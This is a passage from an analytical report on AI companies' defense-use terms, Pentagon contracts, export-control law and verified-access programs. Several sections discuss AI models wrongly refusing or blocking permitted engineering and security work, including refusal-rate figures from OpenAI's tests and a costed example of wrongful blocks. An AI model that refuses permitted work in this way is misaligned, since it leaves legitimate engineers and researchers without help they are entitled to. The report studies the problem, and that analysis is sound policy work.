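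Stronger controls could also block legitimate engineering work. A filter designed to detect work on autonomous weapons could reject a permitted request about a tracking algorithm, even under a contract that allows all lawful purposes.

Critics focused on the wording of the deal, and *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) collects several of their objections. The Pentagon can change its own policies, and agencies have a history of stretching surveillance laws. The cloud restriction may also achieve little, because much of the work leading to an attack, such as identifying and tracking a target, can run in the cloud. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that qualifiers such as "unconstrained" give the company's leaders room to maneuver. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7, saying that surveillance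 and lethal autonomy had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

OpenAI partly addressed this on March 2 by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data. That was one of the practices Amodei had raised. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI says the contract fixes today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that later revisions can't loosen the limits. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It gives a date for the 2023 directive, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law and policy in general, with no date. Other parts of the contract may fix the rules more firmly, but neither side has published the full text.

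Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, thinks critics overstate the importance of a single clause. She says the Pentagon was willing to let OpenAI build a model that refused whatever OpenAI chose, as long as the company didn't try to govern operations through its usage policy. She thinks technical controls are often more reliable than contract terms. But OpenAI has also said it rejected a Pentagon request for language about "minimal refusal rates", so the department did care at some point about what the models refuse.

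### The principles of July 2026

Unlike its usage policy, the principles OpenAI published on July 8 describe which governments the company wants as customers. The United States comes first, as the company's home jurisdiction, followed by key allies. OpenAI accepts that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those, it will consider strategic alignment along with human rights, legal accountability and the risks of the particular project. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government's conduct comes to conflict with the principles.

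The principles also set conditions on how a government runs the system. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate body can oversee its use. High-risk projects should give government overseers the access and expertise they need, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the danger warrants them. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have limited visibility into sensitive work, which makes government oversight more important. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes a program, announced in August, to help oversight bodies build expertise.

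On weapons, the principles are looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February. The red line ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The principles rule out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. A system that chose its own targets within an approved area and time could comply with the principles but cross the red line. OpenAI describes the contract's restrictions as consistent with the principles, which is true in that a project can satisfy both. A future contract could follow the principles and still allow more than this one does.

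### Google, xAI, Microsoft and a French case

Hegseth's January order applies to all AI suppliers, so other companies have faced the same demand as Anthropic. Their full contracts are mostly secret, and the terms described here date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025. In April 2026, Google reportedly agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If so, that term could matter more to an engineer than the general permission, because it gives the customer a way to get wrongful blocks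 fixed.

xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems in February 2026. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with a group of companies that included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The stated purpose was lawful operational use. Microsoft and Amazon also host other developers' models, so a user of their services may have to follow both the host's terms and the developer's.

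France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026, that covers the armed forces and several public research bodies, including the aerospace laboratory ONERA. The models run on French-controlled infrastructure. Several of Mistral's models also carry licenses with no restrictions on use, so the ministry and the company have less to disagree about. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the American dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe.

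### What the exceptions mean for an engineer

The exceptions depend on the customer and the system, not on the engineer's profession. OpenAI's published clause permits "The Department of War" to use the system for all lawful purposes but doesn't mention contractors. Anthropic's looser military policy applied to the platforms through which the Pentagon used Claude, and the companies running those platforms agreed to it. The Pentagon's demand in the fall of 2025 named contractors and subcontractors, which suggests that the Pentagon didn't think the existing terms clearly covered everything they did.

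Government terms may cover an engineer at an air-defense radar company when she works inside a Pentagon system under a government contract, depending on how the contract defines authorized users. If she continues the same task in her employer's ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account, the AI company's public rules apply. Her employer's contract to build the radar for the army doesn't change its contract with the AI company. A small supplier two levels below her employer in the supply chain, with no access to any government platform, has only the public rules unless it gets its own approval.

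No published term from Anthropic or OpenAI explicitly permits weapons design, but broad wording may cover it. Designing a missile for the US military is ordinarily lawful, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" appears to allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for it. None of the three red lines concerns design. The contract still lets OpenAI train its models to refuse the work or set its filters to block it.

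Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 exceptions to the public rules kept the ban on weapons design. By February 2026, Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses except two, and the uses it supported would seem to include designing a conventional missile with a human in control. But that was its negotiating position with one government, and the public ban on weapons work still applied to the company that would build the missile.

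A contract for the agency therefore does little to help the companies that do most of the engineering. Defense ministries write requirements, review proposals and test what contractors deliver, but they rarely design aircraft or interceptors. An official could use a model to find a flaw in a guidance specification, but the engineer who has to fix it may not be allowed to use the same model for that work.

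### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation holds a power over national defense that no law gave it. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael argued in court that Anthropic had wanted the department to call during operations to ask for exceptions, which would be a serious weakness in a war.

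Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions. A limit written into a contract also differs from a veto during a battle, because the customer knows about it in advance and can plan around it or buy from someone else. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors.

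That reply is strong for a single purchase but weaker once a model is built into many systems. Replacing the model can take months, as the Pentagon's own six-month phase-out shows, and a limit that seemed minor at signing may matter a lot in a crisis. If every supplier set different limits, a commander using several models would have to know the limits on each. These problems give the Pentagon good reason to reject such terms at the start, but they do little to justify declaring a company a security risk for offering them.

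One argument for letting suppliers set some limits is that they know their products. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed guardrails on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Similarly, an aircraft engine maker states the temperatures at which its engine is safe to run, and this isn't considered a veto over the air force. The comparison fits autonomous weapons well, because Anthropic objected that its product isn't good enough for that use. It fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic's concern was mainly that the use would be wrong even if the model did it perfectly. Engineering knowledge gives a company no special authority on that question.

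A supplier can also argue that it may choose what to sell, as many businesses do. The law may permit a practice only because lawmakers never imagined it, and in the meantime a company that helps is partly responsible for the result. The Pentagon answers that Congress should close gaps in the law. OpenAI largely agrees. Its principles say that governments that answer to their people should decide hard tradeoffs over force and privacy, and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. But it too reserves the right to refuse some lawful work.

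Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in method than in principle. Anthropic put its limits in the contract, where the Pentagon could see and reject them. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording but kept control of how its model behaves, which may constrain users just as much and is harder for the customer to inspect. Judge Katsas's majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because it feared that a supplier might shape its model to refuse authorized work. Yet the Pentagon signed an agreement that explicitly lets OpenAI decide what its models refuse.

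Legislation would answer the democratic objection better than either method because it would bind every supplier and agency. But it would be slow, and it would probably cover surveillance and the use of force before design work. Until then, a contractor's engineers depend on terms that the Pentagon and a few companies negotiate largely in private.

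## Export-control and clearance rules that already vet people and projects

Export-control law determines which hardware, software and information a contractor's engineers may send abroad or share with foreign colleagues. It applies regardless of an AI company's usage policy, so an engineer can ask a model a question that the policy allows and still break the law by attaching a file that contains controlled information.

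### Two control lists

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. The list's 21 categories include missiles and launch vehicles, military aircraft, fire control equipment and some spacecraft. In a January 2025 revision, the State Department said it keeps an item on the list if the item provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, for firearms, has an inherently military function.

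Most other sensitive goods fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

Much of this sorting relies on measurable properties, such as a drone's endurance and range. In August 2026, BIS (2026) eased its controls on civilian drones by raising an endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, explains that drones below that threshold, with a range under 300 kilometers, can now go to most countries without a license. BIS kept stricter controls on short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, because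 a buyer could remove the sensitive part from a cheap airframe. It also kept restrictions on military users and uses.

A drone that isn't on the Munitions List may still count as a military aircraft under the EAR. If the designer adds any feature for a military customer that a civilian version would not have, however minor, BIS expects the company to review the drone against the stricter military entry. This test depends on why the designer added the feature, whereas Anthropic's phrase "weapons functionalities" concerns what the part does. A special radio connector for an army could therefore trigger the review even if it has nothing to do with a weapon.

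Anthropic and OpenAI both clearly allow their models to be used for the thermal design of a commercial satellite, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control some of the technology for building one, and sending that technology abroad may require a license.

Under rules that took effect on November 18, China requires export licenses for a list of drone-related items, including autopilots specially designed for unmanned aircraft and some drone technology, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

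### The 500-kilogram line

The Missile Technology Control Regime also limits exports of rockets and large drones. The United States and six other countries set up this voluntary arrangement in 1987, and its 35 current partners apply its guidelines through their own laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Category I, the most sensitive group, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their major subsystems and related software and technology. Partners should presume that they will refuse Category I exports, whatever the purpose, and may never export the production facilities. Category II has more flexible rules and includes drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, regardless of payload.

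The calculation has to allow for trading payload against range. A rocket built to carry 400 kilograms for 600 kilometers would still meet the threshold if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) puts space launch vehicles and sounding rockets in Category I with ballistic missiles. Unlike the AI usage policies, it doesn't require anyone to distinguish a launcher from a missile at the design stage, because either could deliver a warhead. Officials then consider who is buying the rocket and why.

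The United States has loosened its reading of these guidelines several times:

- In 2020, it began treating some Category I drones that can't exceed 800 kilometers per hour as Category II.
- In January 2025, President Biden ordered more flexible, case-by-case review of some missiles, drones and launch vehicles for partners with strong export controls. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) adds that launch technology could also go to vetted partners' commercial space programs.
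- In September 2025, the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

On the drone changes, the Congressional Research Service says some observers fear that hostile buyers could convert large drones into cruise missiles, but that RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down that risk. It also cites Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, who worried in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to justify one for conventionally armed missiles later.

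For space companies, policy has changed more than the detailed regulations. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* notes that the State and Commerce departments issued draft space rules in 2024 and that industry criticized the State Department's draft for ignoring what foreign competitors already sell. A new national space transportation policy, dated August 20, 2026, gave both departments 120 days, until December 18, to update their controls.

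### Technical data and the foreign colleague

Export law covers information as well as hardware. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines technical data mainly as information "required for the design, development, production" or later use and repair of a defense article. Blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions can all qualify. The definition excludes engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing descriptions, and information in the public domain.

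Export controls do not cover the rocket equation or the standard Kalman filter, because both are in textbooks. The noise settings for a particular missile's Kalman filter are probably controlled, since they come from that missile's sensors and flight tests and are not in any textbook. An engineer can usually ask a general question about such a filter without revealing controlled data, but she often needs help with the settings themselves.

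The ITAR define "public domain" by listing specific channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and published university research, so not everything on the internet qualifies. The EAR's exclusion for published information is broader and includes unrestricted public websites. Being available online does not by itself make a leaked drawing free to share.

Showing technical data to a foreign national can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if the data never leaves the building. Under the law, an American engineer who lets a French colleague in Denver read a controlled guidance specification has exported it to France. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents, refugees or people granted asylum, who count as US persons. For everyone else, under the ITAR the data counts as exported to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, while under the EAR it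 normally counts as exported only to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

The eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* exempts some activities that sound like exports. These include launching a spacecraft and, importantly for AI services, sending technical data from someone in the United States to a US person in the United States.

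### Controlled data in a prompt

When an engineer pastes a controlled sensor specification into a chat assistant for a summary, the transfer may fit the exemption if an American company runs the model and processes the text only in the United States. If the service sends the text to a data center abroad, that transmission is an export, even if no one there reads it.

The AI company's staff are a separate problem. In 2016, the State Department confirmed that theoretical access to technical data is not a release, so a company doesn't violate the ITAR simply by employing foreign engineers. A release occurs if one of them actually sees the data. That could happen during a safety review, because weapons classifiers are supposed to flag text about seekers and warheads.

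For an ordinary AI service, the export-control exceptions for encrypted data cover storage or transmission at most, because the service has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. A State Department rule in the Federal Register (2019) created an exception for unclassified data that has end-to-end encryption, even when it travels over foreign networks. Commerce has a matching exception, although BIS does not allow intentional storage in Russia or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. These exceptions work for a backup that stays encrypted until its owner retrieves it.

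The engineer's employer therefore needs to know where the AI provider processes and stores prompts, which of its staff can read them, how long it keeps them, and whether it trains on them. A promise to delete prompts right after use reduces the exposure but doesn't change where the provider processed them.

Government cloud services such as Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government run in separate US data centers with restrictions on staff. By 2025, GovCloud offered some Claude models and Azure Government offered some OpenAI models. No official certificate makes a cloud service ITAR-compliant, so the employer still has to control which of its own people see the prompts and answers. An export-controlled file may also contain controlled unclassified information, which Pentagon contractors can put in an outside cloud only if the service meets the federal FedRAMP Moderate security standard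 or its equivalent. Classified information needs systems with separate government approval.

A government cloud doesn't by itself change the AI company's usage policy, so an engineer could handle her data lawfully and still get a refusal.

Export controls can also cover models that a contractor adapts for its own use. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a legal commentary, warns that model files integrated into a controlled weapons platform may be technical data. The contractor would then have to protect the adapted model much as it protects missile drawings.

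### Weapons help for a user abroad

How export controls apply to a model's answers is less settled. If a user in another country gets useful help with a missile from an American model, the AI company may have exported technical data.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. In tests the article describes, the Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR specialist and asked models straightforward questions without trying to defeat any safeguards. Models from four leading US developers each produced information that would likely qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List.

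The institute presents this as a proof of concept. It did not build anything to check the answers, and it keeps the categories secret so that nobody can use them as a guide. The accuracy of the answers could matter legally as well as practically, since it is hard to see how a wrong design is "required" for making a weapon.

The article considers the company that develops and deploys a closed model to be the most plausible exporter, since it controls access and the foreign user is only the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government needn't prove intent or carelessness. The company could still be liable even if a user tricked the model.

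The article gives several reasons why export controls may apply to a model's answers even if, as AI companies might argue, most of its information comes from public sources. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, some training data may not meet the ITAR's narrow definition of the public domain, and an answer to one user is not a publication. The first reason is the strongest for engineering, where much of the value comes from fitting known methods to a particular vehicle.

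The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design or develop a defense article. Section 124.1 applies that control even when all the information used is in the public domain. For example, a human consultant who used a textbook to debug a foreign missile's guidance code would need approval. It is an open question whether an automated answer counts as a service furnished by the AI company.

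Compliance would also be difficult. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking everything on the lists would cut off much ordinary aerospace, electronics and manufacturing work. The Just Security article found no authoritative guidance from the State Department or BIS on model outputs, and it warns that some developers may respond by restricting too much and others too little. It recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and considering what foreign models already offer.

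The Commerce Department briefly took a much broader position on access to models. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The reported concern was hacking rather than missiles. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

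Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the legal basis of the order. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. Commerce also justified a worldwide requirement partly by citing rules about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

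Commerce exempted selected organizations from the Mythos 5 requirement on June 26 and then withdrew the whole order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that access no longer required a license, "including deemed export". Bove (2026) reported on July 1 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

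The old cloud opinions and Just Security's argument can both be right, because receiving a controlled missile design through a chat window may be an export even if opening the window is not. In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips and formally repeals a never-enforced Biden-era rule that had extended controls to model weights. The rule's new limits apply to computing power and do not cover the content of a model's answers, so it does not resolve whether receiving a controlled design this way is an export.

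### What the existing credentials prove

Governments have long checked the people and companies that handle controlled work. Each credential answers a narrow question.

| Credential | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| State Department registration, required of US arms makers and exporters | The company has told the government who it is, who owns it and who runs it | That officials approve of its products or customers; registration gives no right to export |
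| Personnel security clearance | The government investigated a person and found them eligible for classified information up to a certain level | That the person needs a particular document or works on an authorized project |
| Facility clearance | A company has a sponsor for classified work, cleared key managers and acceptable foreign ownership arrangements | That every employee has a clearance or that every computer may hold classified files |
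| Certification under the US–Canada Joint Certification Program | A US or Canadian business has a stated need for unclassified military technical data and has agreed to protect it | That it may export the data or show it to foreign employees |
| End-user statement | The buyer has promised in writing how it will use the goods and whether it will pass them on | That the promise is true |

Registration is the broadest of these checks on US companies, because an arms manufacturer has to register even if it never exports anything. It is also one of the weakest, because it collects information without testing whether the company can be trusted. Clearances involve much more investigation, but an engineer can't apply for one without a sponsor that has a reason to give her classified work. Many legitimate engineers will never have a clearance, including those at civilian satellite start-ups and companies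 that make airport drone detectors.

An AI company most needs to know what the work is for, and end-user statements come closest to providing that information. They are also the easiest to falsify, and a buyer like the Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's misuse report would have little trouble signing a false one. The State and Commerce departments therefore check some exports to see whether foreign recipients use American goods as they promised, and some military drones come with extra security conditions. Nobody can check how a design idea is used in this way after a model has supplied it.

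Outsiders can't easily confirm most of these credentials. The State Department doesn't publish a list of registered companies, and no public database shows who holds a personnel clearance. An AI company that wants to use these credentials for verified access would often depend on documents from the customer or help from the government.

### The European Union's different line

The EU's main dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, depends more on where information goes than on the nationality of the person receiving it. Emailing controlled technology from Toulouse to Texas or making it available online to someone outside the EU is an export. Showing it to a foreign colleague in Toulouse generally isn't, although the regulation restricts technical assistance to some visitors when it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Most dual-use goods move freely between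 member states, but the largest launch vehicles need a license even within the EU, under the same 500-kilogram, 300-kilometer threshold.

Under Directive 2009/43, an EU member state can certify a defense company as a reliable recipient of military goods after considering its experience, its internal compliance program and its record of respecting export limits. The company must also name a senior executive who is personally responsible for transfers and exports. Once certified, it can receive some defense products from other member states under general licenses, without a separate application for each shipment. The European Commission lists certified companies in a public register, so a supplier in Spain can check a German customer's status without asking either government.

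## Access tiers for verified professional users

Governments already check many of the people and companies that do controlled work. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own checks, and they loosen some filters for security professionals and biologists who pass. Neither company appears to offer this to aerospace or defense engineers, but the existing programs show what it would involve.

### Anthropic's two programs

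Anthropic's cybersecurity filters block some work that its usage policy allows, such as attacking a company's systems with permission to find their weak points. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for professionals who run into those blocks:

- Defense Access covers analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organizations and individuals can apply.
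- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks and the development of tools for them. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight operating systems. Each organization can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside evidence of competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with no such evidence can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.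 Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters. The usage policy still applies in full, and at every access level Anthropic bars denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. An email from Anthropic's safeguards team, posted by Fintable (2026), adds ransomware development to the list. It also offers approved users a form for contesting mistaken blocks.

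Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews.

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes being blocked in the morning and getting access about three hours later under an earlier version of the program. Guessing from a few early cases, it suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a particular organization, such as published research or conference talks. If this is right, a similar test would disadvantage defense engineers, who often can't publish their work.

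Anthropic may also have been more cautious about giving defense companies access to its cybersecurity program. In October 2026, the web page for the *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organization might not get access. One was that it "primarily serves military, intelligence, or law enforcement customers", because the risk of someone passing on or repurposing the capabilities was higher. A later version of the page, which also covers the newer Mythos 5.2, omits this passage. Anthropic may have changed its practice or only shortened the page.

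The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Claude Fable with looser filters for approved users. On Fable, Anthropic redirects questions about life-science research and development to its Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, program participants get safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place.

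Anthropic developed the life-science program with the US government and enrolled the first participants by August. In September, it still limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations. On its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply and says it retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The page does not list the evidence applicants must supply, so the cybersecurity program is the more useful model for other fields.

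### OpenAI's cybersecurity program

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added levels for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber defense effort. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports its reach as thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations.

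Approved users get one of two access levels. Daybreak Blue removes the separate cybersecurity filters from some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to do security research and refuse less.

The extra training made far more difference than removing the filters in one of OpenAI's tests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

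These were unusually sensitive requests, so the test doesn't measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defense. But it does show a problem that an engineering program could also have. If a company removed only its weapons classifier, the model itself might still refuse an approved engineer's request.

Individual applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key. They must also pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check of the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organizations apply separately. OpenAI's program terms limit access to the customer's own staff and to authorized, defensive security work. Customers may not share or resell their access without written consent, and they must report unauthorized use immediately. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms,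 the customer must cover third parties' claims against OpenAI.

The terms of a separate version for government work explicitly limit defense contractors to supporting approved government tasks. Contractors may not use it for commercial product development or their own corporate security. For example, a contractor could use it to help defend an air force network, but not to check the software of a drone it planned to sell commercially. OpenAI bars offensive operations in the government version too.

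Approved users can still get refusals. Daybreak Blue users who choose the more capable GPT-6 Astra are subject to its standard safeguards, according to an OpenAI help page. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some users' access after discovering a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access.

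### GPT-Rosalind and biodefense

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, to approved organizations and university labs. In its application form, *Request access*, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The person applying must also pass a government ID check.

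OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access levels. Discovery covers everyday work, such as analyzing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research offers more capable models for advanced biology and requires a further review. Each level has its own biological safeguards. Approved organizations may use the models only internally and can't build them into a product for customers.

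In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for outside developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the program is open to qualified applicants worldwide. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions.

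OpenAI's partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does biodefense work but also designs nuclear weapons. The weapons work didn't disqualify the laboratory because OpenAI's approval covers its biodefense work. The same approach could let a missile manufacturer use the model for an approved satellite project without extending access to the rest of its business.

OpenAI has a separate biology program for its general models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In an earlier help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

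### The gap for aerospace and defense engineers

No AI company appears to offer a public verification program for aerospace, counter-drone or conventional-weapons engineering. Anthropic's usage policy mentions the cybersecurity and life-science programs as examples, so there could be others. OpenAI has not published a way for engineers to apply for its case-by-case exemptions, and Meta allows US defense contractors to use Llama without vetting individual engineers.

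Some aerospace engineers can still benefit from the cybersecurity programs. A user whose firmware work set off Anthropic's cybersecurity filter could apply for Defense Access, and an avionics company could seek Specialized Access to look for security holes in flight software. But neither approval would help if a weapons classifier blocked work on an aircraft's guidance code.

The gap may be temporary. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked and enrolled its first life scientists about two months later, and it announced its weapons classifiers only in September. It may also see less demand from aerospace, where there are few public complaints about refusals.

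### Proposals for access based on identity

The idea of controlling access by user predates these programs. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI discussed keeping powerful systems on central servers and licensing access to them, so the provider could limit harmful uses. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane developed a similar idea, which he called structured access. Wybitul's 2025 proposal applies the idea to individual answers and reserves dual-use ones for verified users.

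The argument for checking users is strongest when the content of their requests reveals little about whether they are harmful. In biology, keyword filters are easy to evade, and comparing a genetic sequence with known pathogens misses new designs. Requests about flight software can be just as hard to judge. Knowing that a user works for a drone survey company makes an innocent explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

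American officials have focused more on nationality and national security. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report those training certain large AI models. The department's short-lived June 2026 order on foreign access to Mythos and Fable was hard to apply because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

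The White House has also tried to influence which companies get access. Administration officials opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations an early version of Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. They cited security, but one source also worried that the extra demand for computing power could hamper the government's own use. An official body that vets users may therefore have interests of its own. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries.

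### What a tier for this sector would need

An AI company would first have to decide whether verification changes only its filters or also its rules. Anthropic's programs change only the filters. A similar program for aerospace would help an airport supplier whose permitted tracking code keeps triggering a weapons classifier, but it wouldn't let anyone design an interceptor. Anthropic would have to change its public weapons rule to allow that, or write an exception into the customer's contract, as it does for some governments.

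The table sets out one possible design. It combines features of the existing programs with the kinds of evidence that export officials use.

| Part of the program | Possible requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible firms | A registered company with an identifiable product and customer | New firms have little to show |
| Employment | Named users on company-managed accounts; the employer reports departures | A dishonest employer can vouch for anyone |
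| Purpose | A contract, export license or customer reference for each project | Documents can be false, and some projects are secret |
| Permitted tasks | A written list for each project, separating sensors from weapon functions | Sensor and weapon software overlap |
| Logging | Prompts, files and agent actions kept for a fixed period | The logs become a target for spies |
| Audit | Regular sampling, with closer review of sensitive projects | Reviewers need engineering skill and permission to see the data |
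| Revocation | An immediate pause, written reasons and an appeal | The firm keeps any code already written |

Access would depend largely on the list of permitted tasks. Any verified aerospace firm could get looser filters for position estimation, flight control and spacecraft docking. Military projects without weapon functions, such as a radar simulator, could require a named customer. Interceptor guidance and fire control would need a change to the rules, and it would be sensible to require a government contract too. The company could still prohibit some work for all users, including work on CBRN weapons and on systems that attack people without human authorization.

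The AI company would also need to pass the approval to the model. If engineers had to type that they were authorized, they might get more refusals, as Scale AI's researchers found in cybersecurity. The company could instead put the user's verified status and permitted tasks in instructions the user can't edit. It would then need to test whether refusals fell, because OpenAI's results show that removing a filter may achieve very little.

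### A constructed example: a small counter-drone firm

Prairie Air Watch is an invented company with 14 employees in Kansas, and the program it applies to is also invented. The company sells drone detectors to regional airports and is developing a drone that catches intruding drones in a net. A defense contractor has asked whether the company's tracking software could also direct a gun.

Six of the firm's engineers each use a coding agent that sends 200 requests a day. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of these requests, the firm has 12 wrongful blocks a day. At $50 each, they cost $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. If applying for verified access takes 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000. Even if approval prevents only half the blocks, the firm recovers that cost in 27 working days.

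The firm submits its two-year-old business registration, an airport contract and the names of the six engineers. One of the firm's officers confirms that the engineers work there and promises to report any who leave. None of them has a security clearance, because airport work doesn't require one. The AI company calls the airport on a publicly listed number to confirm the contract.

It then decides on each project separately:

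- It approves the airport detector and its tracker, and loosens the weapons filter for that project.
- It asks its policy staff about the net, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a net-firing drone is a weapon. They allow it on condition that a person orders each release, and they record the reasons for use in later cases.
- It rejects the gun project, because fire control breaks its public policy and the firm has no exception.

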